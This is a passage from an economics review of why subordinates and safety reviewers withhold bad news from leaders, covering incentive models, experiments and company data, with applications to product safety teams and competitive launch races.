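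If a risk manager makes the choice, the product manager can keep his simple bonus. The risk manager doesn't carry out the project, so he needs no large reward for a result of 30 and has no reason to gamble. The company gains from hiring him if he costs less than about 0.6. Kishore shows that this still holds if the risk manager's evidence is slightly worse than the product manager's, or if he has to make a small effort to get it. Hiring him is less worthwhile if the company can vary the product manager's pay according to which version he chose, because one person can then do both jobs for less money.

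A risk manager who dislikes uncertain pay may be too cautious, because his reward for a cautious project varies less. Even if his pay is fixed, he may worry that an ambitious project will reveal how able he is. The leader knows this, so in Kishore's model she always accepts his advice to take a risk but sometimes overrules his advice to be cautious. She overrules him more often when risky projects are very profitable. If the best result in the example were worth 60 instead of 30, the cautious version would be the right choice 34% of the time instead of 53%, so she would expect to make fewer mistakes by overruling him. Some of the warnings she dismissed would still be correct. Kishore suggests this happened before the financial crisis of 2007, when mortgage securities were earning high profits and several banks' chief executives ignored their risk managers.

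A trader can also sway a risk manager by offering a better job. Landier and colleagues note that the trader behind Société Générale's loss had worked in the back office. A bank could reduce this temptation by barring risk managers from moving to the desks they supervise, but this would make the risk manager's job less attractive.

### When one warning is not enough

Hiring a second risk manager for safety can result in less being reported than with one. In Kishore's model, the leader may have evidence of her own, and she dismisses anyone whose report contradicts it but nobody for saying he found nothing.

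Suppose a leader initially puts the probability of harm at 0.05 and will hold a product if it exceeds 0.25. One warning from the usual test raises her estimate to 0.17, so she still launches, but two raise it to 0.46 and she holds the product. Both reviewers may find speaking worth the risk to their jobs if each expects the other to speak, but if each expects silence, neither speaks because a single warning would endanger his job without changing her decision. Kishore finds that the equilibrium in which both stay silent exists even when the leader has designed their pay to encourage disclosure. It disappears if one warning is enough to change her decision. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said that many people in control functions had seen the danger but expected colleagues to call them "trouble makers" if they spoke up.

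Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, find a similar problem when several people could report an offender. If the punishment is very large relative to what he gains from the offence, each potential reporter becomes more willing to speak when the others do. Their reports can then become almost uninformative, and offences are common. One remedy is a smaller punishment, so a company that dismissed every product manager whose reviewers complained might learn less than one that only delayed the launch.

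### Collecting opinions before the leader speaks

Asking for written assessments before a meeting prevents reviewers from copying the leader or one another. In the earlier example of herding, the second reviewer agreed with the first against his own evidence. If both had submitted their findings at the same time, each would have reported honestly, because either test result would have outweighed the 60% prior probability of safety. The leader would then have received the warning and held the product.

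This needs little more than an envelope and a deadline. But it does little good when everyone already knows the prevailing view, and the same is true of a leader's silence about her own opinion. It also doesn't help a reviewer whose warnings the leader discounts because the reviewer wants a different decision.

### Blurring who reported

Sometimes a product manager can punish whoever reports him. Promising confidentiality may not help, because if the leader inspects only after a complaint, the inspection reveals that someone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study a manager who can threaten to retaliate if his superior intervenes. They find that interventions that respond too closely to reports make it easier for him to target his threats.

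The solution is to intervene sometimes when nobody has complained. If the leader also inspects a random 20% of the products without complaints, a complaint raises the chance of an inspection from 20% to 100%, instead of from zero. Random inspections also make threats harder for the manager to sustain. He would otherwise never have to carry out a threat that silences the reviewer, but now he has to punish an obedient reviewer a fifth of the time or let everyone see that he was bluffing.

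The drawback is that the leader's information gets worse. In the original launch example, the test gives warnings for 260 of 1,000 products, and 80 of those 260 are harmful. If a computer also records a warning for a random 20% of the other 740, the leader sees 408 warnings, of which 64% came from the test, and the probability of harm after each is 0.21. That is below her threshold of 0.25, so she would no longer hold a product because of one warning. To keep each warning strong enough to act on, the computer could add warnings for at most 9% of the remaining products, which protects reviewers much less. She does better to run a second test after each recorded warning. If that also gives a warning, the probability of harm rises to 0.51, and if it is clean, the probability falls to 0.06.

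In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested this protection in telephone surveys of 2,245 workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints. The other workers answered direct questions about their supervisors.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it under direct questions | Increase with automatic complaints |
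|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The researchers could not tell which complaints were real, but they could estimate what share of workers had meant to complain. If a computer records 20% of answers as complaints whatever the workers say, and 26% of all answers are complaints, then the other 6% come from the remaining 80% of workers. That means 7.5% of workers meant to complain. Chatting with workers to build trust, or not asking which team they belonged to, had only weak effects.

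An older method asks respondents to roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. But a worker who fears retaliation can ignore the die and say "no". As more people do so, a "yes" becomes stronger evidence of a real complaint, so workers who would have followed the instructions become afraid to say "yes" too. Boudreau and colleagues therefore have the survey system add the false "yes" answers instead. Workers still have to believe that the system really does this and that nobody can recover their original answers.

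The survey also gives leaders a reason to be wary of demanding corroboration. Among teams with at least one victim, the probability of a second victim of the same kind of harassment was between 8% and 17%. A rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases, and a similar rule for product defects could exclude a report from a lone witness.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A reviewer who wants to look accurate says "safe" whenever safety is more likely than harm. The leader can avoid this by asking him for a probability and scoring it once the outcome is known. Under the quadratic rule, his score is 1 minus the squared gap between his forecast, q, and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 for safety. If he believes the probability of harm is p, his expected score is

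1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on his forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p. If a warning raises p to 0.31, his best forecast is therefore 0.31, even though the product is probably safe. The rule also penalises a reviewer who exaggerates because he wants the product held. His expected penalty grows with the square of his misstatement, as the cost of lying does in Kartik's model, so some exaggeration will remain unless the stakes are high.

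But the leader can score only the products she launches. Suppose she holds back any product with a forecast risk above 0.25. If the reviewer gets a perfect score of 1 for a held product, he will exaggerate dangers so that his forecasts go untested. If he gets zero, he will write 0.25 for a product whose true risk is 0.31, because that gives him an expected score of 0.78. The right score for a held product is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.8125, which is what he would expect from an honest forecast of 0.25. He then expects a higher score from a launch if he thinks the risk is below 0.25, and from a hold if he thinks it is above.

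This arrangement resembles Levitt and Snyder's contract. The reviewer earns most for correctly clearing a product, a moderate amount for a warning that stops one, and very little for clearing one that does harm. The arrangement works only if he knows the leader's threshold and she sticks to it. He earns nothing extra for being precise about risks above the threshold, so she learns that the risk is more than 0.25 but may not learn whether it is 0.3 or 0.9.

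Scoring also gives reviewers little incentive to investigate rare dangers. With a prior of 0.1, a reviewer who skips the test and always writes 0.1 expects a score of 0.91. Running the test raises his expected score only to 0.93, so the company would have to pay him about 46 times the cost of the test for each point of score to make testing worthwhile for him. If harm takes years to appear, he may also have left before anyone can score him.

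### Matching designs to distortions

No single design treats every distortion. The table includes the integrity contracts, dissenters and advocates from earlier sections.

| Design | Distortion it treats | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling pay for a warning | Builders hide failure to earn a success bonus | A limit on how often the leader acts on warnings | She breaks her promise, or effort becomes too expensive |
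| Letting the builder stop the project | The leader intervenes too often | Pay that matches the stakes | She takes the decision back |
| Outside reviewer | Builders defend their own work | Knowledge close to the builder's | He becomes responsible for earlier approvals |
| Separate approval and execution | Bonuses for effort encourage excessive risk | A real veto and pay that does not reward risk | He is too cautious, or the leader overrules him |
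| Opinions collected first | Reviewers copy the leader or each other | Opinions that are not already known | Everyone shares the same strong prior |
| Blurred reports | Reviewers fear retaliation | Trust in the system and a second test | Warnings become too weak to act on |
| Scored forecasts | Reviewers name the likelier outcome | Visible outcomes and a known threshold | Harm is rare or slow to appear |
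| Integrity contract | Pay rewards agreement with the leader | Her opinion on record before she reads the report | She holds an honest answer against him later |
| Dissenters and advocates | Nobody looks for contrary evidence | A leader whom evidence can move | She has already made up her mind |

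## What do experiments and company data show?

Almost any of the models could explain why nobody brings a leader bad news. Her subordinates may want a reward for agreeing, fear looking incompetent, expect her to discount their warnings, or be hiding flaws in their own work. An experiment can isolate one of these motives, though the participants are usually students playing for small sums. Company records cover people with real careers at stake, but several motives tend to operate at once.

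### Telling more than theory allows

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. They ran three main sessions of 28 to 32 people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed the number to a sender, who sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Each could earn up to 110 points. The receiver earned most if the action matched the number, and the sender earned most if it exceeded the number by a fixed bias. No two people played together more than once and nobody judged the sender's ability, so the bias was the sender's only material reason to mislead the receiver.

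The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the message or action followed the number perfectly, and 0 means it was unrelated to the number.

| Sender's bias | Number and message: theory | Number and message: actual | Number and action: theory | Number and action: actual | Receiver's points: theory | Receiver's points: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
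| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But with a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, the messages still contained a fair amount of information.

With a bias of 4, the receivers could have expected 71.6 points by ignoring every message and choosing 5 each time, but they averaged 65.8 because they trusted the senders too much. Some of them were fooled, unlike the superior in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium. The senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

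Receivers could have done better with the message "5". When a sender with a bias of 4 sent it, 44% of the time the true number was 1, because a sender who saw 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5. The true number averaged 3.25. A receiver who took the message literally could expect about 70 points, while one who knew these frequencies would have chosen 3 and expected about 80. A leader can therefore learn something even from a heavily biased reviewer if she knows how much to discount what he says.

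Cai and Wang explain the results by how many steps ahead people think. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they were told. Shrewder senders added their bias to the number, and shrewder receivers subtracted it. Receivers who subtracted the bias from a truthful message guessed too low. This helps explain why, at biases of 1.2 and 2, messages were more informative than the theory allows but actions followed the number less closely. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds, and the results were similar when senders received only a noisy signal of the number.

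A dislike of lying, as in Kartik's model, could have the same effect, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports that participants in Taiwan also revealed more than the theory predicts in a game with five possible numbers, but the same people came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three. A dislike of lying should have affected both games, so part of the extra honesty probably came from the difficulty of working out the best lie. A reviewer who has dealt with the same leader for years has had much more time to work it out than these participants had.

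### Agreeing with the person who sets the pay

*Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) removed the conflict over decisions and studied agreement for the sake of reward. In the experiment, 500 students in Lyon first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a proposed carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. They then played in groups of four, each with three subordinates and a superior. The subordinates answered general-knowledge questions, and the superior could look at their quiz results and their opinions on one of the four topics. She then gave 10 points to one subordinate and 5 to each of the others, and earned 12 points herself whatever she decided.

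In the main treatment, subordinates learned the superior's opinion and could change their own before she saw it. She knew they could do this but not whether they had. Among subordinates who started with a different opinion, 57% moved closer to hers, and 11% matched it exactly.

Only part of this was flattery. In another treatment, a random draw set the payoffs, so agreeing with the superior earned nothing, but 32% still moved closer to the superior's opinion. These people may have liked to conform or been unsure of their own opinion. The remaining 25 percentage points are a rough measure of how many changed their opinion for the money.

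Robin and colleagues then charged some subordinates 1 point for changing an opinion. The share who moved closer to the superior's opinion fell from 57% to 30% when the superior set the pay, and from 32% to 4% when chance set it. The charge nearly eliminated conformity among those with no financial motive to conform, but the gap between the two treatments remained at about 26 percentage points. Small obstacles to agreement may mostly deter people who had little reason to agree.

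When subordinates could not change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the superior's raised a subordinate's chance of winning the larger payoff by 22 percentage points. When they could change them, and the superior knew it, the advantage fell to 10 points. Having the best quiz result raised the chance by more, 32 points in the first case and 35 in the second. Of the 71 superiors whose behaviour Robin and colleagues could classify, 21 responded only to quiz results, 11 only to opinions, 24 to both and 15 to neither.

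Two changes to the superior's position did little to stop the flattery. When her own pay rose with the quiz scores of all three subordinates, she gave more weight to the best score, but 59% of subordinates still moved closer to her opinion. When all three answered the same four questions, which made their scores easier to compare, 62% moved closer.

Prendergast's model cannot explain why these superiors rewarded agreement. In his model, a manager judges effort by her own opinion because she has nothing better. These superiors had a quiz score, the opinions were no guide to performance, and their own pay did not depend on their choice. Robin and colleagues suggest that people favour those who think as they do. This matters for integrity contracts, which keep a reviewer honest only if his answer does not affect how he is treated outside the contract. If a shared taste in paintings can influence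 who gets the larger payoff, it may be hard to stop a leader from treating a reviewer worse for an unwelcome safety report.

Their advice to strengthen superiors' incentives is compatible with Prendergast's advice to weaken subordinates' incentives, since the two concern different people's pay. But a superior's incentives can reduce favouritism only if they reward what her subordinates are supposed to do. For example, paying a leader for completed launches would give her no reason to promote the reviewer who finds defects.

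Subordinates were less willing to change opinions they felt strongly about. Each extra point of conviction, on a scale of 10, reduced the chance that they would move closer to the superior's opinion by about 3 percentage points. Yet they were more likely to move closer on immigration than on music, at least if they were more conservative than the superior. Robin and colleagues suggest that people may agree on contested subjects to avoid punishment as well as to win favour.

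The experiment could exaggerate how readily professionals give in, because a reviewer who conceals a warning may feel worse than someone who pretends to like a painting. It could also understate it, because subordinates met a new superior in each round and had no continuing relationship to protect. The superior also had to choose one winner, which made every round a contest, and Robin and colleagues note that flattery might be less common where she could pay everyone the same.

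### Disliking the messenger

In the models of pay and reputation, the leader has no feelings about the person who reports to her. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on whether people dislike those who bring bad news, even when the messenger had nothing to do with it. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague less likeable than winners did.

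In Boot and colleagues' sunflower model, disagreement is taken as a sign of low ability. That inference cannot explain the dislike here, because a number drawn from a hat reveals nothing about the person who reads it out. John and colleagues also showed that the dislike was distinct from the effect of hearing something you disagree with.

In one experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit at which one nurse told them whether a skin sample was cancerous and another arranged a follow-up appointment. When the news was bad, participants liked the nurse who delivered it less, but not the other nurse. A leader might likewise think less of the reviewer who presents a warning than of the colleagues who helped find the problem. If so, each team member would prefer that someone else present the warning.

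People seem to dislike those who bring bad news partly because they look for a motive behind bad luck. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think that the researcher who told them so had hoped they would. Participants disliked a messenger less when John and colleagues made them aware that the messenger meant well.

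A reviewer may therefore do better if the leader knows that the reviewer wants the product to succeed. But in the experiments, the researchers supplied the information about motives. A reviewer has to convince the leader of his own good intentions, and, as in Morris's model, someone who wanted every product held would have the same reason to claim them.

Some results fit more than one explanation. People disliked bearers of bad news more when the news was unexpected, so a leader confident in a product should react worse to a warning than one who already has doubts. The sunflower model predicts the same thing because an unexpected warning is more likely to be a mistake. In one of the experiments, people also rated bearers of bad news as less competent. In a company, it would be hard to tell whether a leader rated a reviewer poorly because his warning was probably wrong or because she disliked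 hearing it.

The experiments mostly measured how people rated a stranger, so they provide less evidence about what happens to an employee's pay or promotion. They also tested how people react to bad news, not whether messengers foresee that reaction and keep quiet.

### Ideas that never reach the top

In a large company, reports usually have to pass through middle managers. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied how these managers filter employees' ideas at a European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited employees to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager judged whether each proposal was useful locally, useful to the wider business, both or neither. The manager decided with colleagues what to do with local ideas, sent ideas for the wider business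 to superiors, and went no further with those he thought useless.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1986 that a manager with more superiors should pass on more ideas, because others will catch his mistakes. Psychologists expected him to pass on fewer, because he would fear criticism or feel that the outcome was out of his hands.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 proposals and found that managers in steeper hierarchies passed fewer of them upward. One more manager at the second-highest level of a business unit was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas reaching the top. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the ideas that managers could handle locally, which suggests that managers in steeper units did not simply judge ideas more harshly. They were probably not worrying about the employees who submitted the ideas either, because the system did not reveal who had evaluated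 each idea.

However, the estimate relies on comparing only three main business units, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy and size for each unit as a whole. A formula with a constant and two such measures can match any three averages exactly. If managers in one unit passed on fewer ideas because of its culture or line of business, the difference would still appear as an effect of hierarchy and size. The analysis adjusts for the type of idea and for managers' age and experience, among other things, but it cannot rule this out.

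Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students to separate the possible mechanisms. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, and had enough money to check six exactly. The student then chose which ideas to pass on to a simulated superior, who either made the decision or reported to a second superior. Everyone earned more when the organisation made fewer mistakes, so they all had the same goal.

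After 20 identical rounds, the students split into three groups. The first continued as before. The second lost 400 units for each bad idea they passed on, which represented fear of criticism. The third lost 200 units for each idea they passed on, good or bad. This represented lack of control, because a manager has to spend time answering questions about a proposal that others will decide on.

| Condition | Effect of a second superior on the number of ideas passed on |
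|---|---|
| No extra cost | 0.1 more, too small to distinguish from chance |
| Penalty for passing on a bad idea | 0.1 fewer |
| Charge for passing on any idea | 2.0 fewer |

The second superior matters because the first one faces the same costs as the student. If the first superior is unlikely to pass an idea on, the student has little reason to send it. One manager's silence can therefore lead people below him to stay silent too, even when everyone wants the organisation to make the right choice.

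Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control is the much stronger deterrent, but the comparison depends on the amounts they chose for the penalty and the charge. An unchecked idea was about as likely to be bad as good, so passing it on cost about 200 units on average in either group. Students who had checked an idea and found it good could pass it on for free in the penalty group, but still had to pay 200 in the charge group. The experiment shows that people respond to both deterrents, but it cannot show which is larger in companies.

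The employees in the field study were also proposing improvements, not reporting dangers. A middle manager risks little by rejecting a mediocre packaging idea but may later have to answer for blocking a safety warning. The results apply best to vague concerns that nobody has yet recorded as serious.

### Bad news and careers

Evidence from a bank is closer to the case of a reviewer who has a warning to give. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied loan officers at a bank that normally moved them to new borrowers after about three years. Each officer reported on how likely his own borrowers were to repay, so a bad report could reflect badly on his earlier work. As rotation approached, the officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news.

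Their explanation is that a successor was about to inspect the same loans, and reporting a problem himself hurt an officer's career less than having his successor expose it. An approaching rotation gives an officer no new reason to contradict his boss, so this separates the wish to hide one's own mistakes from the wish to agree with a superior. The timing of rotations followed a general rule, so the bank probably wasn't moving officers because they had become more candid.

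The finding is also relevant to Levitt and Snyder's point that an auditor who has missed a fraud has a motive to go on hiding it. A company could reduce that motive by telling a reviewer in advance that someone else will take over his products. The company would lose some of his knowledge of those products, and the rotation would help only if his successor could find what he had missed.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) examined the careers of about 12,000 stock analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage. But among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones had better careers. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts covering companies whose shares their brokerage had helped to sell.

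Optimism helped analysts even after accounting for accuracy, which it should not have done if employers only wanted to identify able forecasters. This fits an employer with other interests, because a brokerage can profit from optimistic forecasts even if they mislead investors. But analysts write for clients as well as for their bosses, so this is only indirect evidence about reports to a superior. Optimistic analysts may also have had other qualities that employers valued, such as a talent for winning clients.

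Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during the crisis. This fits the argument, made by Landier and colleagues and by Kishore, that a separate risk manager can restrain people whose pay encourages them to gamble. But it could also mean that cautious boards both appoint strong risk managers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case raising a risk manager's status at a reckless bank might do much less to reduce its risk.

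None of these studies includes every element of Prendergast's model or the sunflower model. In both models, a subordinate has private evidence, knows something of his superior's opinion, and depends on her judgement of his effort or ability. The table shows what each result helps to establish and what it leaves open.

| Study | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wang | Different interests reduce honest communication even without reputation | Whether the extra honesty comes from conscience or limited reasoning |
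| Robin and colleagues | People agree for reward, and superiors reward agreement that carries no information | Whether they would conceal evidence that matters |
| John and colleagues | Bad news makes a messenger less likeable even when it says nothing about him | Whether messengers stay silent as a result |
| Reitzig and Maciejovsky | Costs of passing on ideas can build up through a hierarchy | Whether hierarchy itself caused the difference between the business units |
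| Hertzberg and colleagues | The prospect of exposure brings out bad news | How well rotation works where problems are harder to find |
| Hong and Kubik | Employers reward optimism as well as accuracy | Whether analysts shade their forecasts to win that reward |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strong risk management and lower risk go together | Which causes the other |

### Reports that nobody made

Company records contain only what someone chose to record. Unusually, Reitzig and Maciejovsky could see the proposals that managers rejected, but they couldn't see the ideas that employees never submitted. They also had to exclude more than half of the 22,958 valid proposals, mainly because of language or incomplete staff records. Another 1,351 were still awaiting evaluation when the campaign ended. If managers in some units dealt with awkward proposals by leaving them unread, the results don't include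 those proposals.

Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, surveyed software project managers and found that the managers biased their status reports 60% of the time. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. The pessimistic reports show that subordinates do not always say what a superior hopes to hear. A manager might exaggerate a project's difficulties to get more time or staff, as a cheap-talk model would predict.

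Such surveys depend on people admitting what they do. Someone who conceals a problem from his superior may also conceal it from a researcher, and someone who has deceived himself does not know there is anything to admit. Underreporting may be less severe for software problems than for the harassment that Boudreau and colleagues studied, but their survey shows how much direct questions can miss when people fear the consequences of answering.

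A better check is to compare reports with later outcomes. Hertzberg and colleagues could do this because borrowers eventually repaid or defaulted, whatever the loan officer had written. A company that reviews products can do the same for those it launches by finding out, after a failure, what its reviewers knew and what they reported. But looking only at failures would make warnings seem more reliable than they were, because many warnings concern products that turn out to be safe. The company would also have to examine a sample of successful launches, and it would still learn little about the products it held back.

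The number of warnings is a poor measure of either safety or candor. A department may produce few warnings because its products are safe or because its reviewers are afraid to report problems. If warnings increase after a company starts to protect its reviewers, the most likely reason is that they are reporting problems they used to keep to themselves. An executive who judges the policy by the number of warnings could mistake the increase for a decline in safety and abandon the policy.

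## What follows for a safety team when the leader wants to launch?

Suppose the reviewer now belongs to a safety team that tests products and can object to a launch but cannot stop it. The leader is confident that the product is safe, has promised a launch date, and bears only part of the loss if she is wrong. Economists did not build their models for this team, so most of the models' predictions about it are inferences. Each prediction depends on an assumption that may not hold in a given company, but company records could show if the prediction is wrong.

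### Which warnings reach her

A safety team is likely to object less once it knows how confident the leader is. Boot and colleagues predict this for analysts, and expect the pressure to agree to depend partly on how far senior executives "tip their hand" before anyone has evaluated a project. They also find that agreeing becomes more attractive to weaker analysts as their evidence gets noisier, so a team testing a new kind of product is probably easier to sway than one with well-tried tests. To check whether the leader's confidence reduces objections, a study could compare reviewers who had heard her announce a launch date with colleagues who assessed the same product without hearing it. A fall in objections after the announcement would not be enough to confirm the effect, because she may have waited until the product was safer.

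Under this pressure, a reviewer should be more willing to report a failed test that the leader can rerun than a judgement of his own. Reporting the test puts less of his reputation at risk, because she can check it without relying on his ability. The warnings she receives will therefore mostly concern dangers for which a good test exists, and she will hear less about new dangers. This assumes that she knows which tests took place, since he can still withhold a test log.

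The leader will also discount warnings from a team known for caution. Suppose one product in five is unsafe. A moderate team flags 80% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones, while a very cautious team flags 95% and 50%. A product flagged by the moderate team has a 67% chance of being unsafe, compared with 32% for one flagged by the cautious team. A leader who holds a product only when it is more than 50% likely to be unsafe will act on the moderate team's flags and ignore the cautious team's, although both justify holding the product at the company's threshold of 25%. The cautious team's approvals are more convincing, because only 2% of the products it clears are unsafe, compared with 5% for the moderate team.

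Some warnings will come too late because a reviewer can have good reason to wait for a second test. Suppose the first test raises his estimate of the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.31, and he expects the leader to cancel the project if he tells her. His colleagues would lose months of work on a product that is probably safe. If he waits, there is a 62% chance that the second test will be clean and he will have spared them that loss. If it gives another warning, his estimate rises to 0.64 and he has a much stronger case.

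Meanwhile, the leader may be promising to launch. With the payoffs of the launch example, one warning persuades her to hold if breaking her word would lower her payoff by less than 2.3, and two warnings persuade her if the loss would be less than 15.6. If that loss grows from 1 to 20 while he waits, two warnings will no longer stop the launch, although one would have stopped it at the start.

Fear of being proved wrong does less to stop a reviewer from hiding a warning when harm is rare or slow to appear. Suppose a product has a 0.31 probability of causing harm, and any harm has a one-in-five chance of coming to light while the reviewer still works there. If he hides his warning, his risk of exposure is about 6%. If he objects and the leader holds the product, nobody will learn whether he was right, even though everyone will see the losses from the delay.

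In *Risk Management Failures*, Stulz (2022) distinguishes flawed assessments by risk managers from corporate decisions that were reasonable at the time but lost money. A reviewer who hid a warning can present a visible failure as bad luck, so it may not count against him. The team will therefore probably speak up more readily about faults that would show within weeks than about equally likely and equally serious harms that would take years to appear.

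Apart from the prediction about the leader's confidence, all of those in the table are inferences.

| Prediction | Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The team objects less once it knows the leader is confident | Her opinion of reviewers affects their careers | Reviewers who have heard her view object as often as those who have not |
| Test results reach her more often than judgements | She can check results and knows which tests took place | Reviewers' private notes show that equally serious judgements reach her just as often |
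| She discounts a team known for caution | She cannot check its warnings herself | The same warning has the same effect whichever team signs it |
| Warnings come late when an early one would cancel colleagues' work | Reviewers care about their colleagues' losses or resentment | Reviewers hold back findings no longer when they expect a cancellation than when they expect a repair |
| The team objects less to rare or slow harms | Reviewers care mainly about failures that could be traced to them | It reports slow harms as readily as quick ones of equal probability and severity |

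### What silence means

If the team does hold back warnings, the leader also has to reconsider the products the team says nothing about. The moderate team examines 1,000 products, of which 200 are unsafe. It flags 160 of the unsafe products and 80 of the safe ones. If it reports every flag, 40 of the 760 products it doesn't report are unsafe, so each has about a 5% chance of causing harm.

Now suppose that only a quarter of the flags reach her. She hears no warning about another 120 unsafe products and 60 safe ones, which brings the total without a warning to 940, 160 of them unsafe. Each of these products has a 17% chance of causing harm. If she assumes that the team is fully candid, she still puts the chance at 5%, about a third of the true figure.

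The table shows how the meaning of silence changes with candour. The last column assumes that the leader holds back every product with a reported flag and launches the rest.

| Share of flags reported | Flags she sees per 1,000 products | Chance of harm after silence | Company's average gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 240 | 5% | 6 |
| Half | 120 | 14% | 4 |
| A quarter | 60 | 17% | 3 |
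| None | 0 | 20% | 2 |

With a threshold of 25%, the leader is right in every row to launch the products with no reported flag, so the company loses money only because flags go unreported. Misreading the team's silence does more damage when a failure would be worse. If a harmful launch cost 90 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to 10%. She should then launch the products with no reported flag if the team is candid, and hold them if it reports only a quarter of its flags. If she wrongly assumes the team is candid, the company loses an average of 6.6 per product, when it could have broken even by launching nothing.

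The leader could detect withheld results by counting the flags. Even if every product were safe, a candid team would flag 10% of them by mistake, so a team that flags only 6% must be holding back results or using a better test than she thinks. But a company that launches only a few products a year won't have enough reviews to tell 6% from 10%.

The leader will also be slow to learn from outcomes that the team is withholding flags. When the team reports no flags on ten products in a row, all ten will turn out safe 58% of the time if the team is candid, and 15% of the time if it reports only a quarter of its flags. If only one harm in five comes to light, she will see no harm from the ten products 90% of the time with the candid team and 71% of the time with the other.

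These figures assume that flags go missing at random. Launching after silence is safer than the table suggests if reviewers pass on their strongest warnings and withhold only the doubtful ones, and riskier if they withhold the warnings most likely to stop a launch.

### When rivals are racing

Competition can lead a company to skip the tests altogether, so there is no warning to suppress. Bouvard and Lee (2019), in *Risk Management Failures* (a different paper from Stulz's), model financial firms competing for a trading opportunity that disappears once enough firms have traded. Each firm decides in advance whether to check that a trade suits it before going ahead, and checking takes time.

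To apply the model to launches, suppose that many companies are developing similar products and the market has room for half of them. Each company finishes its product at a random time, exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 months. One in ten products is harmful, and a review always reveals whether a product is harmful but takes four more months. With the payoffs of the launch example, an unreviewed launch is again worth 6 on average. A reviewed product is worth 9 on average, because the company launches it only if it is safe. A company that is ready after the market has filled gets nothing.

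| What the other companies do | When the market fills | Expected gain with a review | Expected gain without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All review | 12.1 months | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| None review | 6.9 months | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A company does best to review if everyone else does, but to skip the review if nobody else does, because reviewing would then probably make it too late to get a place in the market. The market fills sooner without reviews because nobody waits four months and harmful products also take up places. Every company would prefer that all of them review, since each would earn 5 instead of 3, but no company can bring that about alone.

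A boom makes reviews harder to sustain. Suppose strong demand adds 5 to the payoff from every launch, safe or harmful. Even if all the others review, a company now expects 7.5 with a review and 7.7 without one, so companies stop reviewing. Products are as likely to be harmful as before, and a harmful launch still loses 25, but the companies end up with 5.5 each. Bouvard and Lee find that as time pressure grows, firms decide whether to check mainly by how attractive the market is, and less and less by how dangerous the trades are. They expect the worst failures where checks are slow, opportunities are brief, and a booming market hides rare but very large losses.

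Nobody in this model is biased, and each firm already bears its own losses in full. Making the leader answer for the whole loss from a harmful launch therefore does not end the race, although it would correct a leader with different stakes. Bouvard and Lee favour compulsory standards for the quality of checks. They are more doubtful about taxing trades, because a tax deters good trades as well as bad ones.

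In an earlier version of the paper, Bouvard and Lee (2016) add a conflict inside each firm. Firms must pay traders bonuses to get them to search for opportunities, but the bonuses also tempt traders to evade checks, especially when a rival might get there first. Getting traders to comply then costs more, so each firm settles for less compliance, which increases the pressure on the others. This can happen even if the checks take no time, because careful firms turn down more trades and leave the opportunity open for longer. A product manager who earns a bonus for launching would have more reason to avoid the safety team when a competitor is close behind.

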